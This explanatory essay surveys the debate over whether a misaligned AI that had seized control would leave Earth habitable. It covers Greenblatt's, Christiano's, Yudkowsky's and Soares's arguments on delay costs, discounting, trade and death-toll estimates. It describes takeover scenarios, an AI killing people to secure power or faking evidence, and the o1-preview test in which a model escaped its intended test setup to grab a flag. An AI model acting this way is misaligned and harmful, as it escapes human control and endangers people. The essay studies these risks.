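# Would a misaligned AI spare Earth? The cost of delay in settling the cosmos and the AI's discount rate

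## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long discussed whether a very capable system could take control of the world from humanity. A narrower question is what such a system would then do with the Earth, and whether people could go on living there. Writers who agree that this danger is real give opposite answers to that question.

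Suppose an AI has taken over and wants to pursue a large project among the stars, but nearly every factory, mine and power station it controls is still on Earth. It can build there at full speed, digging up whatever it needs, using the oceans to cool its computers and letting the planet get as hot as it gets. Or it can move the heavy work into space early, keep the damage on Earth within limits that people can survive, and accept a somewhat delayed project. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the second option would require so small a sacrifice that even faint concern for human beings could lead the AI to choose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of such an AI, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the smallness of a sacrifice does not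 give the AI a reason to make it.

### A misaligned AI with all the power

An AI is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines the word in roughly this way, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system towards a goal that only approximates the one they intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers more accurate. Or a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. On this definition, misalignment comes in degrees, and mild cases are harmless. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental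 convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system would qualify if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The dispute about Earth concerns severe cases, in which an AI's goals seriously conflict with its developers' intentions and no other group of people controls it. Even an AI misaligned enough to seize the world could still care a little whether people live.

Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power held by civilisation on Earth. He excludes cases in which the AIs buy their power from people in deals they mostly honour, and cases in which digital successors of human beings keep a real share. After such a takeover, no government or army can force the AI to spare anything, so the fate of Earth depends on the AI's own motives, on how several AIs deal with one another if they share power, and on whatever some distant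 third party might offer. Someone who thinks a takeover very improbable can still ask what would follow from one.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what has become the standard explanation of why an AI with an arbitrary goal would have a use for a planet's worth of metal. He argued first that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating digits of pi, making as many paperclips as possible, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He then argued that some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources is an obvious candidate for such an aim, because calculating more digits of pi or making more paperclips takes more material and power. The argument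 is strongest for goals that can never be completed, such as calculating every digit of pi.

Thorstad objects that this shows only that power would be useful. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. To predict a catastrophe, he argues, one has to show that the AI would pursue power whatever the consequences for people. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of the standard view. He models an agent whose goals are random, to represent an observer's ignorance of them, and asks whether it would more likely than not choose the options that give it more power. He finds some truth in the idea, but also many situations in which nobody could rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He concludes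 that the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that has already taken over is about as close to absolute power as any agent could be. Thorstad's objection is still relevant to whether such an AI would spare Earth, because an AI with scruples that it will not drop for a large gain might leave Earth alone.

An AI that holds all the power and has a use for resources has good reason to build fast. The result would be industrial expansion, a rapid growth of machines, power use and mining in which factories build more factories. Greenblatt argues that this would kill everyone, even without malice, if the AI had no motive to prevent it. The AI might boil the oceans, break up living things for energy and material, or take the planet apart. He allows that some AIs might not care to grow quickly. But if several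 AIs share power, one that does want to grow quickly is enough to start the expansion, unless the others reach an agreement with it or fight it.

### Settling the cosmos

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could spread from Earth to other galaxies without breaking any known law of physics. They rely on the von Neumann probe, a machine that lands somewhere and builds copies of itself from the material it digs up. Because the probes multiply on arrival, a civilisation could settle a galaxy without spending the enormous resources needed to send a full fleet. They compare the machine to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still builds an oak, and they settle on 30 grams for the part that does the copying. They keep 500 tonnes, the weight of a design from 1980, as an upper limit. Launchers at home would accelerate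 the probes, which would carry fuel only for braking. Depending on the type of rocket used to brake, the probes could travel at 50, 80 or 99 percent of the speed of light.

All this takes a great deal of energy, and the nearest large supply is the Sun. A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. Its builders would take a planet apart for the material. The workforce copies itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that scale is no obstacle given enough time and energy. Once the swarm was running, about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling every galaxy within reach, which is why their paper is titled "Eternity in Six Hours".

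The swarm would also threaten life on Earth by blocking its sunlight if the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that leaving a gap that follows Earth around its orbit is physically possible but hard to arrange, and that the collectors' waste heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. To spare Earth, the AI would therefore have to preserve its sunlight as well as its land and seas.

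Even the best probes could never reach most of the universe, because the space between clusters of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those observable from Earth.

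These figures assume travel at the speed of light. A probe moving at a tenth of that speed could get a tenth as far in every direction, so it could reach a thousandth of the matter. The figures also assume the most widely accepted model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits may be wrong if that model is wrong.

Timing matters because the reachable universe is always shrinking. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can obtain less. In this debate, the delay is how much later the AI's whole settlement of space runs because it spares Earth. Time lost at Earth delays every later stop, since each probe leaves and arrives late. The fractional cost is the share of everything the AI could have obtained that it gives up because of the delay.

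### Patience

A delay can matter because galaxies are lost in the meantime, but also because whoever is waiting may value a later benefit less than the same benefit now. The yearly rate at which they value it less is their discount rate. Suppose a bank offers a customer £100 today or £105 in a year, and the customer does not mind which. That customer has a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. A customer who would wait a year for £101 has a lower rate, and one who would not wait for less than £200 has a very high one.

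A patient AI has a discount rate of zero, or one so small that it makes no difference over millions of years. It values a galaxy in the far future as much as a galaxy tomorrow, so delay harms it only by putting some galaxies out of reach. An impatient AI loses those galaxies too, and values each galaxy it does reach less than if it had arrived sooner. Greenblatt adds that several kinds of preference could make an AI act as though it had a high discount rate, including some that nobody would naturally call impatience.

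### What could happen to people

Discussions of whether an AI would "keep humans alive" tend to run together outcomes that are very different for the humans:

- The AI leaves Earth habitable and people go on living there. Only this counts as sparing Earth.
- The AI ruins the surface but keeps people alive in shelters that it builds and supplies.
- The AI copies people's minds from their brains and runs the copies on computers. A mind that continues in this way is an upload.
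- The AI records people, as stored scans or frozen bodies, and might revive them later if it found a reason to.
- Everyone dies.

Greenblatt ranks three of these by how much the AI would have to give up. Leaving Earth habitable requires the most, shelters require less, and uploads can require less still. An AI with a very slight concern for human survival might therefore satisfy it with one of the less demanding options. Greenblatt notes that such an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping the human population safe in a shelter. So even a sound argument that the AI could keep humans alive at little sacrifice does not show that it would spare the biosphere.

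Stored people are the hardest to classify. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that a paused upload is as good as dead, since the AI might restart it only if it met another civilisation that valued human minds, which is very unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that an upload which never runs again counts as death. But he expects an AI that had bothered to make uploads to run them if it had any motive at all, because running some of them would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale. He also counts an upload made against someone's will as a death if the person would still object after reflection. Another reader suspected that many people, including religious people who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

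The outcome also doesn't have to be the same for everyone. An AI might kill a large part of humanity while taking power and then leave the planet habitable for the survivors. That would count as sparing Earth in the sense used here, even though it would be the worst disaster in history.

In all of these cases humanity has lost control of its future. The AI would set the terms on which survivors lived and decide what became of the galaxies. The two camps hardly differ on this. Greenblatt expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if it kills no one. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement, think survival is very unlikely and that most ways it could happen would still be catastrophic for humanity.

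### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for expecting a misaligned AI to spare Earth has four premises:

1. Leaving Earth habitable would delay the AI's settlement of space only briefly.
2. A brief delay would cost the AI only a tiny fraction of everything it could obtain.
3. The AI gives human survival on a habitable Earth at least enough weight to pay that fraction.
4. Nothing else leads the AI to kill people or ruin the planet.

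If all four hold, the AI spares Earth.

The length of the delay (premise 1) is mostly an engineering question. It depends on how soon heavy industry could leave the planet, how much slower that industry would grow away from Earth's materials and oceans, and whether the AI could make up the lost time later.

Premise 2 concerns how much an AI loses from a delay of a given length, which varies between AIs. A patient AI's loss depends mainly on how quickly galaxies pass out of reach. The discount rate can matter far more for an impatient AI, so a delay that a patient AI would barely notice could be a large loss for it.

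Most of the philosophical disagreement is about premise 3. Part of it is whether the AI would care about people at all. Greenblatt points out that the motive need not be kindness, since another party, such as an alien civilisation the AI later met, might reward it for having kept humans alive. If the AI does care a little, it might be willing to give up a fixed fraction of its wealth for Earth, however rich it became. Or it might compare Earth with the particular galaxies it would lose by waiting, and prefer the galaxies. The fractional cost is the right number to look at only if the AI cares in the first way.

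Premise 4 covers considerations other than what the AI would lose by sparing Earth. Killing people might help the AI take or keep power. Its training might also have left it with a goal about humans that is as bad for them as death. Rivals also complicate premise 2, because an AI in an industrial race with other AIs could lose a large share of its resources to them during a delay that would make almost no difference to it if it were alone.

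Premises 2 and 3 together compare what the AI would lose by sparing Earth with what it would be willing to give up. The smaller the loss, the less the AI needs to care about humans, but an AI that doesn't care about them, and that nobody would reward, would not accept even the smallest loss. An AI unwilling to give up enough to keep Earth habitable might still give up enough to keep some people alive in shelters or as uploads, so the argument can hold for those people even if it fails for the planet.

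## The case that sparing Earth would cost almost nothing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the core of this case in a reply to Nate Soares's 2023 blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had argued that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them, because it could use the energy in living things and in sunlight and would not want people to build a rival AI. Christiano agreed that a takeover might well kill billions, though he put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99. He objected that Soares had never asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone.

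### What the AI would give up

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by not sparing Earth. Nearly all of that gain comes from building faster. Building as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, while keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Christiano added that if AI progress is as explosive as Soares and Yudkowsky expect, the delay should be hours or days.

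Christiano found Soares's other reasons even weaker. Burning the biosphere for fuel might speed up the AI's work, he thought, but by much less than ignoring environmental damage would. On the risk of people building a rival, he reckoned that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. A second commenter thought the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, since the guards would not use much more energy than the people themselves.

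If the AI gains so little from taking Earth, the gain is unlikely to determine what it does. A faint wish for humans to survive would be enough to save them, but Christiano acknowledged that a faint wish for them to be gone would be just as decisive.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, since the world economy produces something over $100 trillion annually. Christiano thought most societies would pay far more than that for things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a billionth, the top of his range, would be only about $100,000 a year, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per person. The comparison is imperfect because $100 is a small sum as well as a small fraction, while a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

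The most direct statement of the argument about Earth itself is an answer to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of questions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 December 2025. The respondent estimated that keeping Earth from overheating would delay the AI's settlement of the universe by around a month. An AI that did not discount the future would lose something like one part in a trillion of the settlement's value. The respondent considered the resources needed to keep preserving Earth's sunlight and steering waste heat away from it negligible compared with the energy and matter of the galaxies.

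This person put the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life at 15 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most things, is built. That figure includes futures without a takeover, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's 50 percent, which assumes a takeover. The person was worried about an AI that discounts the future, fights between AIs, and AIs that attempt a violent takeover despite poor odds because they expect their developers to shut them down soon.

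Greenblatt's estimate of the same loss is higher than one part in a trillion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Sparing Earth would also force the AI to do more of its growing in space. In the discussion below his notes, Greenblatt guessed that this would delay a patient AI by less than three years and probably less than one, a loss he still put at around a billionth of its resources. The loss might be a trillionth or less if the AI kept people only as uploads.

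The thousandfold gap between those figures matters mainly if the AI cares so little that it would give up only a trillionth. An AI about as generous as people are would be willing to give up either amount.

Nearly all of the AI's loss from sparing humanity would come at the start. Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then finishes the expansion. An AI that preferred uploads would also have to pause to gather people and scan their brains, and he thinks the two delays would be similar. After that, the upkeep is trivial. He expects that a patient AI would lose almost nothing by giving humanity a whole star after a few decades. Rough arithmetic supports this, since 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each make 2,000 billion billion stars.

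### From a small motive to a death toll

To estimate how many people would die, Greenblatt first puts the chance that the AI has a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. He then puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20 percent. It might not be enough because the AI is so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values, or because several AIs are in an industrial race that they cannot call off. The AI might also never get round to sparing people. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that are unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take few resources. An AI could have the same failing, although one that was already running a vast industrial expansion might do better. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 0.68 chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough, which Greenblatt rounds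 to 70 percent.

He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares a good deal more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources. Such an AI would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk a little further. His final estimate is about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

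Expansion is one of three ways Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill people. His estimates for all three, assuming a takeover happens, are as follows.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to do something as bad to them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% |
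| All causes | 50% of people on average | 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

An AI that is still fairly weak might kill people during its takeover to make its victory more certain, a motive unrelated to settling other galaxies. Greenblatt kept his estimate for such deaths fairly low partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI would not. He replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI that waited could steadily build up its power.

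All of these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. Later in the discussion he became more pessimistic about the expansion, putting the chance that it kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent. A commenter in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?* became more optimistic, lowering their estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to 20 percent.

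Greenblatt's figures also concern people rather than the planet, since they count people who survive in shelters or agree to be uploaded as alive. The chance that the AI spares Earth is at most the chance that somebody survives, and is probably much lower.

### Why an AI might care a little

The motive could come from the AI's own preferences or from outsiders who offer it something in return. Greenblatt's revised estimate is a 35 percent chance that the AI itself cares enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75 percent chance that outsiders would offer the AI enough to do so, provided that it cares about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 percent, close to his original 85. But he accepts that they are correlated, and the 75 percent is conditional,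 so on his revised numbers the chance of a small motive should be lower than 84 percent.

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano made a fuller case that an AI might spare Earth because of its own preferences. He used "kindness" to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. Christiano thinks people care a little about what actual cows want, whereas someone who only liked the look of cows would happily replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. People do kill cows, but they get something substantial from it, and he doubts they would do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He guessed that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weak agents exist.

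Humans are the only minds of this kind that anyone has been able to examine. Christiano argued that if they give a millionth of their resources, it is odd to be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth, which is a million times less. One objection is that a kind species will mistake its own quirk for a universal trait. He answered that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, whatever the species' own character, so people did not pick the question because they happen to be kind. The objection would be fair if people had noticed that humans like art and concluded that AIs would like art too.

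This answers the charge of bias well, but it still leaves a sample of one. Christiano therefore also argued that the way minds form gives reason to expect kindness. Human preferences are a jumble, and the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them favour the weak. Such a slight preference would probably survive, because it barely disadvantages the mind that has it. Yudkowsky has pointed to many accidents of human evolution and history that made people kind, and infers that other minds would lack them. Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. He reasoned that if so many unrelated things push a mind towards kindness, other minds will probably have been pushed towards it by different things.

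Christiano could point to pressures toward kindness in AI training. Developers train current systems to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people, and then to behave in ways that users like. An AI in training does well by being kind to people, or at least by appearing so. Soares and Yudkowsky expect this training to produce something else that only looked like kindness in the situations the AI met during training. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't directed at making people kind either, and that the pressures toward kindness in humans were if anything weaker.

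Christiano found one counterargument persuasive up to a point. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dim and had little time to remove their kindness once they were clever enough to see where it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano thought this would erode kindness only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training, and he granted that enough training of that sort would erode it. In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he concluded that he could see someone putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10.

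Greenblatt emphasises respect for agents that already exist. If humans kept control of their future and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, he doubts that humans would do anything as bad as killing them, even though the planet could be turned into computers. He thinks that even fairly committed utilitarians would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would lack this scruple, because it would see no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. Greenblatt accepts this, and claims only that the scruple is natural enough to arise fairly often, even if developers shape an AI's values only as much as makes commercial sense.

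One reader replied that if AIs were at all likely to respect existing agents in this way, the problem of aligning them would be 90 percent solved. That seems too strong, because an AI that cared just enough to give up a billionth of its resources to leave people alone might still deceive them, disarm them and take everything else. Another reader worried about an AI that cares for whales and chimpanzees as much as for people, because protecting so many creatures would take far more resources. Such an AI might be able to keep people alive in shelters, but wanting to keep whales alive would give it more reason to leave the oceans alone.

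### Payment from outside

When a reader asked how much of his optimism came from trade, Greenblatt said perhaps 60 percent. In the simplest version of this trade, the AI later meets aliens who care what happened to humanity.

Christiano also suggested that a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which another AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers. The civilisation could then reward that AI if it treated those makers well. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. He thought humans would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to secure their survival this way.

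Some writers go further and argue that two parties can cooperate without any contact, which they call acausal trade. Each works out what the other wants and provides some of it, expecting the other to do the same by the same reasoning. Greenblatt grants that most civilisations might have better uses for their resources than rescuing someone else's humans, but a small minority would be enough because sparing Earth would take so few resources. The AI would also have to take such reasoning seriously. Soares called one form of it "mumbojumbo", and Greenblatt doesn't think it's obvious that an AI would accept it.

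The buyers also might not pay for a living Earth. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader suggested that some might prefer a pristine stored copy of humanity, and others might want a zoo. Stored minds would suit the widest range of customers, and the AI could rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wanted that too. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death. He also thought that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources. The reader's point is still strong when applied to the planet, because a buyer who is merely curious about humans has no reason to pay for a habitable Earth, unlike one who cares about what humans want.

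A participant in *Quick polls on AGI doom* quoted a related idea, in which the AI uses a small amount of resources to spare humanity as a signal to other superintelligent AIs that it will cooperate with them. The signal would have to be visible to those AIs and hard to fake. If the AI could convincingly fabricate evidence of flourishing humans, it might not spend even the few resources needed to keep real ones.

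### Survival without power

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth. He expects what he calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives and may live very well but never gets more than a tiny share of the reachable universe.

He doesn't expect an AI that kept people around to treat them badly. Humans harm other species mostly because protecting them is expensive, or because their suffering is a by-product of something useful, as on factory farms. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human beings, so it would have no reason to put them in such conditions. With enough of an advantage over them, it could look after them properly using very few resources. But humanity would have only a small share of the universe's matter and energy. No one living within that share could ever become the equal of the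 AIs in charge, and it would limit how long people could last in the very distant future, when usable energy runs low.

Nesov has estimated about a 20 percent chance of extinction, about a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmos, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of a future warped against what people would have wanted. That leaves about 77 percent for permanent disempowerment.

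Earth itself might not be spared in this version. Nesov thinks the AI may lose least by digitising everyone, then running them as uploads or rebuilding their bodies at a more convenient time. It could then start its industrial expansion on Earth at once. He also allows that a sufficiently stingy AI could skip the scanning and recreate humanity later from genetic data and the records on the internet. In that case, everyone now alive would die, although humanity would in a sense continue.

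Nesov says an AI would not spare Earth merely because doing so required little sacrifice. The AI must also start with at least as much concern for humanity as people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if keeping it alive were safe and required almost no sacrifice. He thinks AIs might pick up that much concern from human writing and from partly successful attempts to give them good values.

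## The case that a low price would not save Earth

Soares and Yudkowsky expect the AI to fail Nesov's condition that it start with some concern for people. They grant that an AI that wanted to keep humanity happy could do so with a negligible share of its resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives its own reflection, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He doesn't think anyone is on track to do either.

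### Using Earth as well as the stars

Soares argues that an indifferent AI does not have to choose between mining asteroids and taking Earth's biosphere. It can do both, and it will collect any resource that yields more than collecting it uses up.

He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth holds roughly as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, and Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a finished Dyson swarm would gather that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. By this rough calculation, living things are worth burning only early on, before the AI has a swarm. Soares's reason for burning them is that the extra energy could slightly speed up the AI's thinking or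 its probes, and so let it reach some galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Even if the gain is as small as Christiano thinks, an AI that places no value on living things would still benefit from burning them.

The same goes for the oceans, as coolant for the AI's computers, and for the rock, as material for probes. Even an AI that left both alone would have a use for the Sun. Besides the Dyson swarm, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a more ambitious scheme in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, in which the AI could lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants. This would capture energy from fuel, most of which the Sun would never burn. By default, either project would leave Earth with little sunlight.

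One objection is that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that people can't yet turn the matter in a cow into something they would like better, and that herds may shrink once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and those that remain survive because some people enjoy having them. Soares thinks people could survive for the same reason if an AI enjoyed having them around.

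### A rich man's $77

Yudkowsky's best-known version of the argument is about sunlight. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, or π*r*² / 4π*d*², where Earth's radius *r* is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance *d* from the Sun is 150 million kilometres. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for that much light to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

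He was attacking the claim, popular among people who want AI development to go faster, that superintelligent machines will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. When readers took him to be saying more, he explained how narrow his point was. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but the reason would be almost entirely that he wanted it, not that he had $170 billion. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are vastly more things than that to buy, so he would probably never get to any particular one.

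In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, though it would be easy, and that hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill enough sugar to keep its ants well fed. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They write that the AI would not spare even that unless it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with the power. This is a stricter test than Greenblatt's, in which the AI sets aside a small share of its wealth for people regardless of what else that share could buy.

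Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is close to Greenblatt's estimate that the AI would give up about a billionth of its resources by sparing Earth, but this is a coincidence. Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's light, while Greenblatt's is the share of the reachable universe lost through delay. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrialisation threaten people much more than the swarm does, so an AI that left a perfect gap for sunlight could still have made Earth unlivable years earlier.

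Arnault was an awkward example because, as readers commenting on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out, he has given about $100 million to charity. That is 0.06 percent of his fortune and 1.3 million times what Yudkowsky imagined asking for. It would have been correct to predict that so rich a man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another reader said that an earlier version of the essay had used Bill Gates and had answered this objection by saying that Gates gives a lot away, but for his own purposes and not to whoever asks.

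Humanity's request also differs from a stranger's. People would be asking to keep something they already have, which one reader thought easier to grant than an arbitrary wish. There is also only one Earth, whereas Arnault has good reason to turn strangers away as a rule, because giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him around $600 billion, more than three times what he has. Another reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

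The best answer to this came as a mock speech by a future AI called GPT-100. It refuses to keep an Earth for humanity because all the earlier generations of AI would then want one too. It adds that humans wiped out many harmless species and set aside little for them beyond a few national parks, mostly on land of low value and mostly for people's own enjoyment. Someone replied that Earth is probably no larger a share of the Solar System's planets than the parks are of Earth's land. Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of the planets' mass. A third reader suggested weighing the parks by what they could produce, and others answered that parks produce little because governments forbid building and mining in them, even near large cities where the land would be valuable.

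I don't expect more examples of this kind to settle the dispute. States give up real income to preserve wild places that most of their citizens will never visit, so even slight preferences can lead them to forgo large sums. But in every such case, somebody already had the preference. Yudkowsky is right that an AI's wealth is no reason to expect a gift from it. Whether the AI would want to give anything is a separate question, and the example of a French billionaire is poor evidence either way.

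### Buying the sunlight

People might hope to trade for their sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

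Under Ricardo's law, both countries gain from trade if the Sylvanians go on living in Sylvania, but the law doesn't rule out that Freedonia would gain more by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them. To buy their sunlight, people would have to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

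A critic in the same discussion complained that this ignores the drawbacks of violence. People fight back when something tries to take them apart, other agents learn to distrust whoever does it, and the atoms in a human body are easy to replace with other raw material. Resistance mostly stops being a problem once an AI has taken over completely, and distrust matters only if there are other agents whose trust the AI needs. The AI would gain very little by using people for raw material, but even a small gain could be reason enough if it would lose nothing by doing so.

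### Why not a contented AI?

All of this assumes an AI that wants the last sliver of light. Why wouldn't it take a few gigawatts and stop?

Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs on ever harder problems makes them more tenacious. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text the model was supposed to capture. Yudkowsky compares this tenacity to that of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without anything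 like passion. Someone could write a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but it would be no simpler to build.

He also makes a more technical argument, though hesitantly, because he has found that people misunderstand it. An AI that was satisfied with little might still build a successor that wasn't. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred odd preferences, more energy would probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better, which is enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun.

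The o1 episode shows persistence at a set task, which falls short of an unlimited desire for energy. The argument from a hundred preferences is more interesting, because Christiano's case for kindness starts from nearly the same premise. Both arguments could be right about the same AI, which would then have a desire it could never satisfy and also a faint kindness. People's survival would depend on what exactly that kindness was directed at.

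### Slight caring of the wrong kind

Some people hope that an AI would spare humans because humans happen to satisfy one of its preferences. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has said that it will make its AI care about truth and curiosity, and that such an AI would keep humans because they produce truths and are interesting. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something much more so. Even if it preferred humans to everything else, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. Similarly, breeders who wanted meat produced chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Farmers who cared about egg counts put hens in miserable conditions,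 and the people who press for better treatment do so because they care about the hens.

This is a good argument against xAI's plan, but not against Christiano or Greenblatt, who hope that an AI would care slightly about what existing people want. Soares thinks that even this preference would probably lead to something most people would hate. He and Yudkowsky make the case most fully on the *If Anyone Builds It* page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions or billions of others, and devotes a billionth of the universe to it.

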